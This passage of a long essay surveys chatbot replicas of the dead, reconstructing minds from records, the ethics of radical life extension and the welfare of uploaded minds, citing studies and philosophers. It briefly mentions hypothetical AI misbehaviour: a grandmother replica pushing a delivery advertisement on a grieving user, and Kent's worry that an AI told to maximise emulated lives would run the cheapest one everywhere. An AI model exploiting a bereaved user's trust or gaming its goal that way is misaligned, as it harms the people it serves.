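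Building a replica takes little money or skill. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 users in China, 20 of whom had used general-purpose chatbots such as Doubao, DeepSeek or ChatGPT. Others use specialised services. One of the first, Project December, became known in 2021 because a man had used it to talk to a simulation of his dead fiancée. OpenAI reportedly cut off the service's access to GPT-3 for breaking safety rules, and Project December continued with its own technology. More recently, according to Dazed, an app called 2wai began offering avatars of relatives, and Meta patented a system that could keep posting and commenting for users after they die.

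A replica of this kind copies what a person put into words, not how their brain worked. A model trained on the emails of Anna, the violinist, might apologise for lateness exactly as she did, but it would have no access to anything she never wrote down.

### Could a superintelligence rebuild someone from records?

*Digital Immortality* (Turchin, 2018) advises people to record as much as they can about themselves now, so that a superintelligence can reconstruct their minds later. Turchin calls this plan C, with life extension as plan A and cryonics as plan B. The Terasem movement, founded by the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, has a similar plan. It calls the collected data a "mindfile" and the future software that would turn it into a conscious being "mindware". Ray Kurzweil has kept boxes of his father's letters for this purpose, and has said that a replica of his father would be "more like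 my father than my father would be". In a book extract published by Znews, he calls such copies replicants and expects some eventually to have bodies grown from the original person's DNA. He also wonders whether people would have to remarry a dead spouse who came back as a replicant.

The difficulty is that many different minds could have left the same records. Suppose that Anna stole a ring from her aunt when she was nine, told nobody, and never did anything because of it that anyone recorded. Another possible Anna never took the ring. Both write the same letters and give the same interviews, so nobody could work out from these which of them had lived, however clever they were. Information theorists call the general result the data-processing inequality. If M is Anna's mind, R is the records, and g(R) is anything a computer works out from the records alone, then

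I(M; g(R)) ≤ I(M; R)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A superintelligence might get far more out of Anna's letters than a biographer would, but it could not get out more than they contain. If only 100 yes-or-no facts about her left no trace, about 10³⁰ different Annas would fit the records.

One reply is to keep more records, but even a very detailed diary holds far less information than a brain. Robert Shields, who kept the longest diary Turchin mentions, wrote an entry every five minutes for decades and produced 35 million words, or about 1.4 billion bits. The brain's 170 trillion synapses would hold about 120,000 times as many bits even if each could only be strong or weak.

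This comparison is unfair to Turchin because much of a brain's wiring probably does the same job in everyone. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that an adult's long-term memory holds only about a billion bits. If Landauer was right, Shields's diary was long enough to hold everything Shields remembered. It didn't, because he filled much of it with meals, medicines and his blood pressure. What a record covers matters more than its length, which is why Turchin wants people to take tests, describe themselves and start with the facts that best predict what they will do.

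A superintelligence would also know a lot about people in general, and could consult Anna's DNA and her friends' memories of her. Suppose this let it guess each of the 100 missing facts with 90% accuracy. It would get about 90 of them right, but its chance of getting all 100 right would be about one in 38,000.

A defender can say that 90 is enough. Turchin offers two standards. Under the strict one, a copy is the same person if it differs from the original no more than she would after a night's sleep, which he very roughly puts at 0.1% of her personal data. Under the mild one, the copy may differ as much as she would if she forgot the past year, as long as her friends would recognise her and she would recognise herself. Rothblatt would have psychologists examine the copy.

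The strict standard is reasonable, but nobody could apply it to the dead, because the memories in doubt are ones that nobody recorded and that friends and psychologists could not check. Testing the method on living people would be better, since they could say whether the replica had guessed their secrets. The mild standard is flawed because a reconstructed Anna would have invented memories rather than the gaps of a woman who has forgotten a year, and she might feel guilty for the rest of her life about a ring she never touched.

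Parfit's view of survival is more helpful to the defender. If psychological continuity is what matters, and it comes in degrees, then a copy that is 90% right might preserve much of what Anna cared about. Turchin leaves it to future AI to settle whether the copy would really be her. He also suggests thinking of the copy as someone closer to you than your own child. That is much easier to believe, but people do not survive by having children. In a later paper, *You Only Live Twice*, Turchin expects a future AI to reconstruct him only with "some level of functional fidelity".

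Keeping records is cheap and is very unlikely to reduce anyone's chances of living on. But if a well-preserved brain still contains a person's memories, records are a poor substitute for it, because they leave out the memories that person never told anyone about.

### What replicas do for the bereaved

Existing replicas mostly affect the living. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 16 people aged 22 to 50 each chat with two kinds of replica for about 20 minutes. In the terms of Morris and Brubaker's *Generative Ghosts* (2024), a "reincarnation" speaks as the dead person, and a "representation" describes them in the third person. A researcher gave GPT-4 the participant's short description of the person, lightly edited its replies and pasted them into the chat.

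Participants almost always found the reincarnation more believable, and one said it gave her the closure she needed. Another preferred the representation because it felt less like impersonation. Several ignored the difference and addressed the narrator as "grandma" or "grandpa". They cared more about tone than facts. One man's replica stepfather got the facts right, but he stopped believing in it after a single greeting that his real stepfather would never have used.

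Many participants worried about dependence on the replicas, usually in other people rather than themselves. One woman found talking to a replica of her grandmother deeply meaningful but feared that her brother could become addicted to asking it questions that no answer would settle.

Li and Lan's interviewees had used replicas for between one month and two years, so they could describe more of what happens over time. Most reported relief. One had felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She knew the replica was not real, but she felt as if her grandmother was forgiving her. Users also worked hard to maintain the illusion. One man attributed mistakes made by a replica of his uncle to his uncle's age.

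Some of the effects on memory are worrying. One woman was forgetting her father's sternness because she did not want him to be like that. Another showed an old photograph to her grandmother's replica, which produced a vivid story about wrapping a scarf around her granddaughter's neck on a windy day. The woman could not remember this and began to wonder whether it had happened. The program had filled a gap with something plausible, as a superintelligence would have to do with Anna, and the invention was beginning to affect the memory of someone who had known the grandmother.

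These two studies cover 42 people in total, and neither can show whether replicas help or harm. Manning and colleagues saw each person once and recruited only people willing to try a replica. Li and Lan recruited from social media discussions of digital mourning and required at least a month's use, so anyone who tried a replica and hated it was unlikely to take part. Neither study compared users with similar mourners who had no replica. A third interview study, *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, found that people expected both comfort and dependence, but this doesn't show how replicas actually affect users. In June 2025, *Mental Health Professionals' Views on Artificial Intelligence as an Aide for Children* noted that nobody had yet tested the psychological impact of talking to griefbots.

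A proper test of whether replicas worsen grief would not be very difficult. Roughly one bereaved adult in ten develops prolonged grief disorder, a severe grief that does not ease with time. If replicas doubled that rate, a trial that gave them to 200 mourners and withheld them from another 200 would have about an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

### Children, and people who never asked for a replica

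Without such trials, proposals for protecting the bereaved have to rely on imagined cases. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, invent three companies whose products are already technically possible. One sells replicas of dead parents to families with young children. Eight-year-old Sam talks to a replica of his mother. It corrects him when he refers to her in the past tense, and it starts describing an in-person meeting with him. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would restrict replicas to adults, because no company can show that they are harmless to children. That seems right for a boy of Sam's age but less obviously right for teenagers, such as Li and Lan's youngest interviewee, a 17-year-old who was talking to a replica of a celebrity she admired.

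In another case, a dying man named Henry secretly makes a replica of himself and prepays for twenty years. After the funeral it starts emailing his adult children. His son ignores it and gets a barrage of reminders, while his daughter finds it comforting at first and then exhausting. The company refuses to turn it off because its contract was with Henry. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose a rule of mutual consent, under which the person imitated and the people meant to talk to the replica would both have to agree first, and the people talking to it could stop at any time. They would also keep replicas off social media, which would rule out the system in Meta's patent.

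Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want companies to warn users of the risks and explain what the software can and cannot do. The ethicist Nora Freya Lindemann goes further and proposes regulating griefbots as medical devices. They object that this would cover only products meant to help with grief, not those sold for companionship or entertainment.

### Can a replica wrong the dead?

A replica might comfort everyone who uses it and still wrong the person it imitates. Whether it can harm them depends partly on what welfare is. Under hedonism, nothing that happens after death can affect a person's welfare. Under a desire account, it might, because people often have desires about what happens after they die. In a review of a book by the Swedish researcher Carl Öhman, Ings compares insulting the dead to insulting someone behind their back, which wrongs them even if they never find out.

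Öhman and Floridi (2018), in *An Ethical Framework for the Digital Afterlife Industry*, call the data people leave behind an "informational corpse". They want companies to treat it as museums are supposed to treat human remains, with respect for its dignity and not merely as a source of profit. At a minimum, they say, companies should tell customers how their data may appear after they die. Companies also should not let a replica become radically different from the one the customer signed up for, which matters because an ordinary software update could change the replica's personality. Finally, users should upload only their own data, which would forbid replicas of dead relatives and friends unless those people had made them themselves.

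Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think such a ban is not feasible, partly because companies would struggle to verify that the dead had consented. They would instead have companies ask the relative questions, such as whether the dead person ever talked about how they wanted to be remembered. This is a weak safeguard, since grieving relatives can easily convince themselves of the answer they want. Verification is also easier than they suggest, because a company could refuse to imitate anyone who had not registered while alive. A more serious problem is that most of Li and Lan's interviewees never used a specialist company. Even strict rules for the griefbot industry would not stop someone from pasting a dead parent's messages into a general chatbot.

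Advertising is easier to regulate. In the third invented case, Bianca uses a free replica of her grandmother Laura. While she is cooking Laura's carbonara, the replica advises her to order a carbonara from a delivery company instead. She feels she has disrespected Laura, but the replica's provider gives her no way to delete it. The advertisement could harm Bianca by exploiting her trust, and it uses Laura's voice to sell something Laura would never have recommended. It is hard to think of anyone other than the advertiser who has a good reason to want this.

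Companies also have subtler reasons to misrepresent the dead. In *The Political Economy of Death in the Age of Information*, Öhman and Floridi (2017) expect a company that offers the most appealing version of someone to outsell one that offers the most accurate. They point to Eter9, a social network whose software imitates its users when they are offline or dead. The software seeks out contact with other users, so an antisocial person would leave behind a sociable replica. What comforts the bereaved can differ from what does justice to the dead even when nobody is making money, as it did for the woman who was improving her father herself by forgetting his sternness.

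Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose that companies retire a replica when the relative who made it asks, or after a long period without use, so that people can part with it properly. Hollanek told the University of Cambridge that this might involve a kind of digital funeral. Polskie Radio (2025) reported in November that Hollanek had told the Polish news agency PAP that the industry is largely unregulated.

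### Does the replica have any welfare?

The case for treating an upload cautiously is that it would reproduce the organisation of a brain that was certainly conscious, which a chatbot playing Laura does not do. One of Li and Lan's interviewees was deeply moved when her grandmother's replica apologised for being able to hug her only "in emptiness", but a program that predicts what a loving grandmother would say would produce such a line whether or not it felt anything. Some philosophers think language models might have experiences. If they do, they could presumably have them while writing software as well as while playing Laura, and there would be no reason to think of the experiences as hers.

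Turchin suggests that if computers turn out to be incapable of experience, a superintelligence could grow a biological brain to hold the reconstructed mind. This would create a living person who believed she was Anna, and her welfare would matter even if she was mistaken. Ending her life would be killing someone, unlike deleting a present-day replica, which might upset Anna's sister or go against Anna's wishes.

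## Would a much longer life be good for those who live it and for others?

Most arguments for longer lives rest on the deprivation account of death, which the American philosopher Thomas Nagel defended in 1970. On this account, death is bad for the person who dies because it takes away the good life she would otherwise have had. A healthy 30-year-old who dies in a car crash loses about fifty years, while a 90-year-old with heart failure may lose only one. If the 30-year-old had stopped ageing, she would lose about 1,400 years in the same crash.

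The deprivation account implies that extra years make a life better if they are good. MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, accepts that a healthy 80-year-old has reason to want to go on living, but denies that more years add value to a life that is already full. He says one more beach holiday would not improve such a life, just as finding another self-portrait by Rembrandt would not make Rembrandt a greater artist.

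The Rembrandt comparison works only if the extra years would be like the earlier ones. Rembrandt died at 63, and another forty healthy years might have given him time to develop a new kind of painting. MacLean also says that people's idea of a full life has expanded as they have lived longer, since most people in rich countries now expect to see their grandchildren grow up. If so, people could one day consider 300 years a full life, and his argument is not a reason to stop at 80.

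### The Makropulos argument

In a play by Karel Čapek, an elixir has kept a singer named Elina Makropulos alive to the age of 342. Nothing gives her joy any more, so she refuses another dose and dies. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that any endless human life would eventually become as joyless as hers.

Williams distinguished conditional desires from categorical ones. A conditional desire, such as wanting food when hungry, assumes that one will be alive and gives no reason to stay alive. A categorical desire, such as wanting to bring up a child or travel the world, does give someone a reason to go on living. Williams thought that an immortal whose character stayed the same would eventually run out of things that could interest her. If her character changed enough for new things to interest her, the later life might have nothing to do with what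 she wants now, and might not even be hers.

Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, reconstructs the first half of this argument roughly as follows:

1. Any categorical desire will be exhausted in a finite time.
2. A person can pursue only a finite number of them.
3. An endless life is longer than any finite time, so an immortal will run out of categorical desires.
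4. Without them she will be permanently and intolerably bored, and will have no reason to live.

The philosopher John Martin Fischer objects that mortals get bored too, and their lives are still worth living. Gorman answers that Williams means the reaction of someone who has no projects left, which is worse than ordinary boredom.

The first two steps are easier to attack. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works and might never finish. Fischer adds that many pleasures are repeatable. People do not give up music, good food or sex because they have had them before, though someone who climbs a mountain to prove that she can may never want to climb it again. MacLean agrees, and sees no reason anyone should tire of *Pride and Prejudice* if they leave enough time between readings.

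Aaron Smuts, another critic, responds to the worry about changing character that people's desires already change gradually, with new ones overlapping the old. Few of a ten-year-old's plans survive until she is 50, but she still has good reason to want to reach 50. This reply is persuasive, although over many centuries nothing of the original character might remain. On Parfit's view of survival, a 40-year-old would then have only a weak stake in the woman she would be at 900, though at 900 she would have as much stake in the following year as anyone has now.

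The Makropulos argument is much weaker against radical life extension than against immortality, because it relies on infinite time. Someone who took up a new project every twenty years would need only 70 of them to fill 1,400 years. People who do not age can still die. Gorman concludes that some people might enjoy living forever, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This is sensible advice about an irreversible choice, but a person who tired of life at 600 could stop the therapy and let ageing resume. In the podcast *We Should Want Immortality* (2024), Fischer prefers radical life extension to true immortality because it leaves a way out.

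People who tire of a very long life may still find it hard to let it end, because, as MacLean observes, the desire to live can outlast any reason for living. At 85, his mother had Alzheimer's disease and no interest in anything more than six months ahead, yet she exercised regularly and took her medicines every day. A bored 600-year-old might likewise carry on out of habit or fear.

Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, sees a different difficulty in that radical enhancement would change the values by which people later judge it. He thinks people have to choose by their current values, but that these usually include some openness to change. He favours moving in small steps. This suits life extension well, because a person of 40 only has to decide whether to have another treatment, not whether to live to 1,000.

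### Purpose when machines do everything better

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang doubts that people with no fear of death would be motivated to do anything interesting, according to Centauri Dreams' *Do You Really Want to Live Forever?* (2024). But many people in their twenties work hard at difficult things without thinking about death. If superintelligence ends ageing, it may weaken motivation more than losing the fear of death would, because even a scientist with seemingly inexhaustible curiosity could just ask a machine for the answers.

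Bostrom discusses this problem in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*. Under what he calls shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work and people fill their time with leisure. Under deep redundancy, much leisure loses its practical purpose too. Someone who jogs to stay healthy could take a pill instead, and a father teaching his daughter to read would know that a robot could teach her better.

Bostrom replies that people could still enjoy themselves, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt goals that require their own effort. A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole but wants to get it there with a club. Other goals depend on what people want from one another. If Anna's sister wants Anna to play the violin at her wedding, a machine that plays better would not give her what she wants.

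Chess supports part of this reply, since millions of people still play it even though computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. But chess was always a game, and a doctor who wanted to save lives would lose something that no game could replace, at least if her work was valuable partly because her patients needed it. Superintelligence would bring this loss whether or not people lived longer, though a longer life would give them more years to feel it.

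### Raising the baseline of mood

Boredom is also a feeling, and technology might be able to remove it. After good or bad fortune, people's moods tend to return to a typical level, which depends partly on their genes. Pearce's plan to motivate people by degrees of bliss depends on raising this level. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposes raising it with drugs and genetic changes until even people's worst days feel good.

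One case suggests that biology allows at least a modest version of this. In the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*, Habib and colleagues (2019) described Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare mutation that raises her level of anandamide, a natural chemical that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She has very little anxiety and hardly feels pain, but she is often forgetful and has burned herself and noticed only from the smell.

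Under hedonism, Pearce's proposal would completely answer Williams if it worked. Elina Makropulos would enjoy singing at 342 as much as she ever had, and would take the elixir. Under an objective-list account, her life might still be empty even though she felt better about it. Raising people's baseline mood would also make it harder for them to know when to stop living. People now take misery as a sign that something in their lives has to change, and someone who felt wonderful whatever happened might go on for centuries with a life that her younger self would have thought worthless.

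### How long people want to live

For *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), the Pew Research Center asked roughly 2,000 American adults whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Of these, 38% said they would and 56% said they would not, although 68% thought most other people would. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years.

More people want a much longer life if they expect to be healthy. Donner and colleagues (2015), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, found that about three-quarters of respondents would want to live to 120 or beyond if they were guaranteed mental and physical health, and 57% would without the guarantee. Experience Life's *The Elixir of Youth* reports that the psychologist Catherine Bowen found that bleak expectations of old age seemed to reduce the wish for a long life. She thinks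 people who would rather die young may underestimate how well they would cope.

These answers are weak evidence about what people would do, because the therapy is hypothetical and most people who say at 30 that they would be content to die at 90 have not yet faced that decision. The surveys do suggest that much of the opposition is to a long period of frailty, which a therapy that stopped ageing would prevent.

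About half of Pew's respondents thought such treatments would be bad for society, and two-thirds thought longer lives would strain natural resources.

### How many people there would be

In a population whose size is steady,

N = B × L

where N is the number of people, B is the number of births per year and L is life expectancy in years. The world now has about 132 million births a year. If that continued and everyone lived for 1,400 years on average, the population would eventually settle at about 185 billion.

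If everyone in the world stopped ageing tomorrow, the population would at first grow by about 126 million a year, compared with roughly 70 million now. It would reach about 20 billion after a century and 98 billion after a thousand years. Growth in the first few decades would therefore be slower than people often imagine, but 20 billion is still far more than anyone has planned for.

Holding the population at 10 billion instead would require births to fall to about 7 million a year. About one person in 70 would be under 20, compared with a third now. Chiang says the wish to live forever is "fundamentally in conflict with the desire to have children", and on these figures he is right about humanity as a whole. Couples could still have two children, but would have to spread them over 1,400 years.

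The number of children per woman affects population size more than how long people live. In Orbiter's *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension*, the philosopher John K. Davis considers a world in which people live to 150 and every other woman has one child. He finds that the population would rise by a third and then decline, because each generation would be a quarter the size of the one before, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … comes to 4/3. The same kind of sum gives an upper limit for other birth rates, even if nobody ever died.

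| Further children per woman, in every generation | Most people there could ever be, starting from 8.3 billion |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 billion |
| 0.75 (South Korea's rate in 2024) | 13 billion |
| 1 | 17 billion |
| 1.5 | 33 billion |
| 2 | no limit |

South Korea reached its low birth rate without any law against having children. But Koreans have only a few decades to have children, and a woman who stayed fertile for centuries might have one every hundred years and end up with fourteen. Davis therefore wants governments to impose what he calls Forced Choice, under which people who extend their lives must limit how many children they have. In *Life Extension and Overpopulation*, he also answers the objection that societies would fail to enforce such limits and so should not extend life at all.

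Enforcing a limit on births would be unpleasant, since the obvious penalty for an extra child is to withhold the therapy and let a parent age and die. A tax would be kinder, but the rich could afford to pay it. There would be time to try gentler policies first, because the population would grow slowly. Singer notes in *Do We Really Want to Live to Be 1,000 Years?* (The Moscow Times, 2012) that delaying menopause would also let women have their first children much later.

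### Longer lives or more lives

If the world's population is held at 10 billion, longer lives mean fewer births. Over a thousand years, there would be about 137 billion births at today's life expectancy of 73, but only about 7 billion if people lived for 1,400 years. The total number of years lived would be the same in both cases.

Peter Singer, an Australian utilitarian, argued in the early 1990s against developing a pill that would double lifespans to 150. Russell Blackford describes the argument in a 2009 post for IEET, a technology-ethics institute. In Singer's scenario, the second 75 years are good but slightly less happy than the first, and only half as many people can be born. Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells* illustrates the argument with numbers. A billion people living for 150 years at 4.5 units of happiness a year would have 675 billion units,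 while two billion people living for 75 years at 5 units a year would have 750 billion. Singer concluded that the pill would make the world worse, although each person who took it would have 675 units instead of 375.

In *Superlongevity and utilitarianism*, Walker (2007) disputes the premise that the added years would be less happy than earlier ones. He argues that research on happiness suggests the later years of life are on average the happiest, and that the happiest people would be the most likely to choose longer lives. The second point is plausible, but the first extends a trend among people in their sixties and seventies to ages that nobody has reached.

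Blackford accepts Singer's premises but rejects the goal of maximising total happiness. He thinks a benevolent person would want whatever lives come into existence to go as well as possible, and would therefore develop the pill. This principle is attractive, but on its own it would favour a world with one supremely fortunate person over a world with billions of slightly less fortunate ones. By 2012, Singer was much friendlier to anti-ageing research. He suggested that fewer, longer lives might be better because people who never exist cannot know what they are missing.

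People disagree partly because they evaluate outcomes differently. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose count, which favours extending their lives. On an impersonal view, the lives of people whose existence depends on our choice also count, so extending existing lives has to be weighed against having new people replace those who die.

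In *Life Extension versus Replacement*, Arrhenius (2008) tests whether any theory can explain why extending lives seems better than replacing people, even when total welfare is equal. In his example, five billion people either live for 200 years, or live for 100 years and are then replaced by another five billion who live for 100 years. Every year is equally good, so total utilitarianism ranks the two outcomes as equal.

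One way to favour extension is to subtract a fixed amount, k, from the welfare of each life before calculating the total. If n people have long lives with welfare 2w, the total is n(2w − k). If 2n people have short lives with welfare w, it is 2n(w − k), which is lower by nk. Each extra person adds another deduction of k, so the same amount of welfare gives a higher total when it is divided among fewer people.

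Arrhenius objects that k would have to be very large to match what most people think. Suppose a couple can either give their child 80 very good years, or have a second child who gets 80 while the first gets 41. With k set at 40 years, the first option scores 80 − 40 = 40 and the second scores (41 − 40) + (80 − 40) = 41, so the theory implies that the couple should have the second child and let the first die early. A higher k would avoid this result but worsen another problem. Even at 40, a life of 39 very good years counts as a loss, so creating enough such lives would be worse than creating a million people in constant agony.

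Another proposal counts it as a harm when people are worse off than they could have been. The five billion who die at 100 are harmed because they could have lived to 200, but nobody is harmed by never existing. This explains the preference for extension better, but enough additional short lives can still outweigh the harm. Suppose ten people could have 10 units of welfare each, for a total of 100. If they have 1 unit each instead, and 200 new people also have 1 unit each, the total is 210. Subtracting 9 units of harm for each of the original ten leaves 120, so the theory still ranks the many short lives above the ten long ones. Giving harm absolute priority would prevent this, but then sparing one person a pinprick could justify making billions of future lives barely worth living.

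Nobody has fully solved this problem, and *Extension and Replacement* opens by saying that a compelling justification for preferring extension is hard to find. But the failure of these theories is not a good reason to let people die. If replacement were always as good, it would be no loss if everyone died at 40 and others quickly took their place. The preference for extension does seem to weaken with age. The philosopher John Broome, whose theory Arrhenius criticises, is unsure whether giving a 100-year-old another century is better than giving a century to someone new. The answer is even less certain for someone who has already lived 900 years.

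### Unequal access

Singer worries that the rich would get the therapy first, and that poor people would face death at an age when rich people had lived only a tenth of their lives. De Grey answers that prices fall, as they did for computers and AIDS drugs. The history of AIDS drugs supports him only in the long run. Effective combinations arrived in 1996 and cost over $10,000 a year. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered them for $350 a year, but five years later most Africans who needed treatment still did not have it, and millions died waiting.

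Davis defends life extension even if some people never get it. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he divides people into the "Haves", who can afford the therapy and take it, the "Will-nots", who refuse it, and the "Have-nots", who cannot afford it. He argues that the Have-nots would suffer from seeing others live so much longer, but that a ban would harm the Haves far more, since each might lose centuries of life. The reviewer finds his central arguments unpersuasive.

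Davis is right that a ban would not give the Have-nots any extra years. His comparison is less convincing if the Haves' long lives raise the price of land and food. It also leaves out a better alternative to a ban, which is to publicly fund the therapy for everyone. Ageing causes most health care costs in rich countries, so their governments might save money by funding it.

### Lasting power and old ideas

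Wealth could also become more concentrated among people who never had to pass it on. Someone who invested $100,000 at age 30 and earned 3% a year above inflation would have about $37 million at 230. Inheritance taxes would rarely apply to her, so governments would have to tax wealth while its owners were alive. Returns would probably fall if everyone saved like this, but those who started first would still be richer than those who started later.

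An opinion piece in UnHerd raises the concern that life extension could produce ageless autocrats. Most dictatorships seem to outlast the dictator anyway. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. But a surviving regime can still become less brutal. Within months of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors released more than a million prisoners, whom he might have held for centuries if he had not aged.

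There is better evidence that death helps new ideas in science. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After their deaths, their collaborators published much less in the same field, while outsiders published about 8% more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. The outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge these scientists while they were alive.

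An 8% increase is a small benefit compared with the loss of a leading scientist, and universities could get some of it by limiting how long anyone controls a laboratory or a journal. Social attitudes can also change without older generations dying. Baunach (2012), in *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America from 1988 Through 2010*, attributed about two-thirds of the growth in support for same-sex marriage to people changing their views and one-third to younger generations replacing older ones. On that evidence, attitudes in a society without ageing would still have changed, but more slowly.

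Davis expects longer lives to make societies wiser, better educated and less violent. His reviewer compares this to the confident predictions, after the fall of European communism, that liberal democracy would spread everywhere. Nobody has studied people with young brains and 300 years of experience. Rejuvenating the brain would help if old people resist new ideas because their brains have aged. But if they resist because their careers and reputations depend on old ideas, it would make the problem worse by giving them centuries longer to defend those ideas.

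## How well would uploads live?

A person who stops ageing still has a body that can get hungry, injured or ill. An upload would have none of these troubles unless somebody programmed them in. People can copy software, speed it up, back it up, edit it and own it, and any of these could make an upload's life much better or much worse. Backups would protect Anna, the violinist, from accidents, but a captor could also use one to restart her after she had killed herself. An edit could cure her depression or make her content with cruelty. If she ran at a thousand times human speed, she would experience about nineteen years in a calendar week, whether she spent it pleasantly or alone in an empty virtual room.

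### Copies, speed and time

The amount of life that uploads live is a simple product:

subjective life-years = copies × speed × calendar years

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of Anna at five times human speed for ten years. Together they live for 50,000 years. With better hardware, the company might run ten times as many copies ten times as fast, for a total of 5 million years. Now suppose that a small error in the virtual body, which an engineer might have prevented in an afternoon, gives every copy a backache for one minute in each hour. The copies would spend over 83,000 years in pain, longer than 1,100 ordinary human lifetimes.

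This sum treats a year at high speed as a full year of life, which Bostrom and Shulman think is right. It also counts every copy separately, which is more controversial if the copies live identical lives.

### Does a second identical life add anything?

Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines a 21-year-old named Alice who is dying of a disease that has spared her brain. Doctors have just enough time to scan her, and programmers can then run the rest of her life on a computer *N* times. Alternatively, the doctors can scan *N* different patients and the programmers can run each life once. Nothing from outside reaches the computers, and every Alice gets identical inputs, so all the Alices have the same experiences and none learns of the others.

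If each life has value *V* and values add up, *N* Alices and *N* different people are both worth *N* × *V*, and repeating Alice is the better plan because it needs only one scan. Kent finds this hard to accept and describes two ways to deny it. Under "replication inferiority", *N* Alices are worth less than *N* different people. Under "replication futility", which is stronger, they are worth no more than one Alice.

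The best argument that running identical copies is futile assumes that consciousness depends only on the pattern of information processing. If so, a thousand runs of the same program might produce a single set of experiences. Kent adds that it is hard to say what counts as one run. Someone could imagine dividing every wire in a computer lengthwise and describe the machine as two computers doing the same thing side by side, but few people would believe that this creates a second mind. Bostrom and Shulman instead hold that two runs produce twice as much experience as one.

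Futility looks much less plausible when the life is a bad one. Suppose Alice's emulated life is agony. If futility is true, someone who has run it once can run it a million more times without making anything worse. That is very hard to believe, and the argument about information processing applies to unhappy lives as much as to happy ones. Inferiority is easier to defend, because variety may have some value of its own. A billion different people would make a more interesting universe than a billion Alices. But each Alice would still enjoy her life as much as if nobody had repeated it.

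Uploads who lived in the real world would meet different people and soon stop being identical. Kent thinks this does not fully solve the problem, because briefly seeing a slightly different shade of red should not turn a worthless repetition into a valuable life. Anyone who discounts identical lives therefore has to discount very similar ones too, and say how similar is too similar. He also worries that an AI told to maximise the number of emulated human lives might find the one that takes the fewest resources to run and run it everywhere.

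### Getting more welfare from less

Uploads could live without disease or chronic pain, in any simulated surroundings they could afford. Anna might practise every morning in an empty concert hall and walk home through the Vienna of 1900. She might also adjust her own mood, which would help with boredom but not necessarily with a lack of purpose.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that some digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", which get far more welfare from the same resources than any human can. The simplest reason is that they might need fewer resources to live. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

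Digital minds might also feel more pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Designers could create digital minds without this imbalance, whose pleasures were as good as torture is bad.

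Other accounts of welfare give similar results. Under an objective-list account, digital minds might have more and deeper friendships than humans can, and finish far more ambitious projects. Under a simple desire account, a mind designed so that its strongest wish was for at least fourteen stars to exist would be extremely well off, because that wish is already satisfied. This seems a better reason to doubt the simple desire account than to build such minds.

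Most of these advantages belong to minds that designers build from scratch. An upload would inherit the brain's pleasures and pains, including the imbalance between them. Anna could turn down her pain and live faster, but if she asked for bliss beyond anything a brain can produce, the resulting mind might not be Anna.

Uploads are also a long way from being cheap to run. An upload running at five times human speed would cost about $350 million a year, or $70 million per year of experience. Health services in rich countries commonly pay tens of thousands of dollars to give a patient one more healthy year. At $50,000 each, $70 million would buy 1,400 of those years. The price of computing would have to halve more than ten times before a year of upload experience cost less than an extra healthy year for a patient.

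### Free copying and falling wages

Robin Hanson pictures a much less luxurious life for uploads. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she accepts if she thinks the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. While lawyers' wages stay above that level, she has reason to accept again, and each new copy pushes wages down. Most uploads might refuse such offers, but a few willing ones would be enough to have this effect. Before long, a large share of contract lawyers would be copies of one woman, and many other lawyers would be out of work.

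In Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans*, Hanson describes the wage that would result:

wage = hardware + (training ÷ copies) + premium

The premium is the extra pay needed to get two good uploads to compete for the job. If training a lawyer costs $100,000 and a million copies split the cost, each copy has to earn back only 10 cents. The wage then falls almost to the cost of the hardware, an upload's equivalent of food and shelter.

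Hanson thinks such lives would still be worth living. The uploads who copied themselves most would be those who value life even when it is hard, so their descendants would soon make up most of the population. In his later book *The Age of Em*, he adds that poor uploads need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain or sickness, and that they could have excellent entertainment and a comfortable retirement. Poverty would also hurt their pride less than it does now, because nearly everyone would be poor.

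In a review for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why employers would not use hunger, exhaustion and pain to make uploads work harder. Hanson answers that employers hardly ever use pain on skilled workers today, so it probably does not work well. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and fear of execution strongly motivated them to build a bomb quickly.

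Caplan is right that Hanson's argument depends heavily on workers' freedom to leave. The argument from selection is also weaker than it seems, because it shows only that most uploads would want to go on living. That counts in favour of their lives under a desire account, but it is little evidence of welfare under hedonism, because selection would favour uploads who wanted to continue regardless of how they felt.

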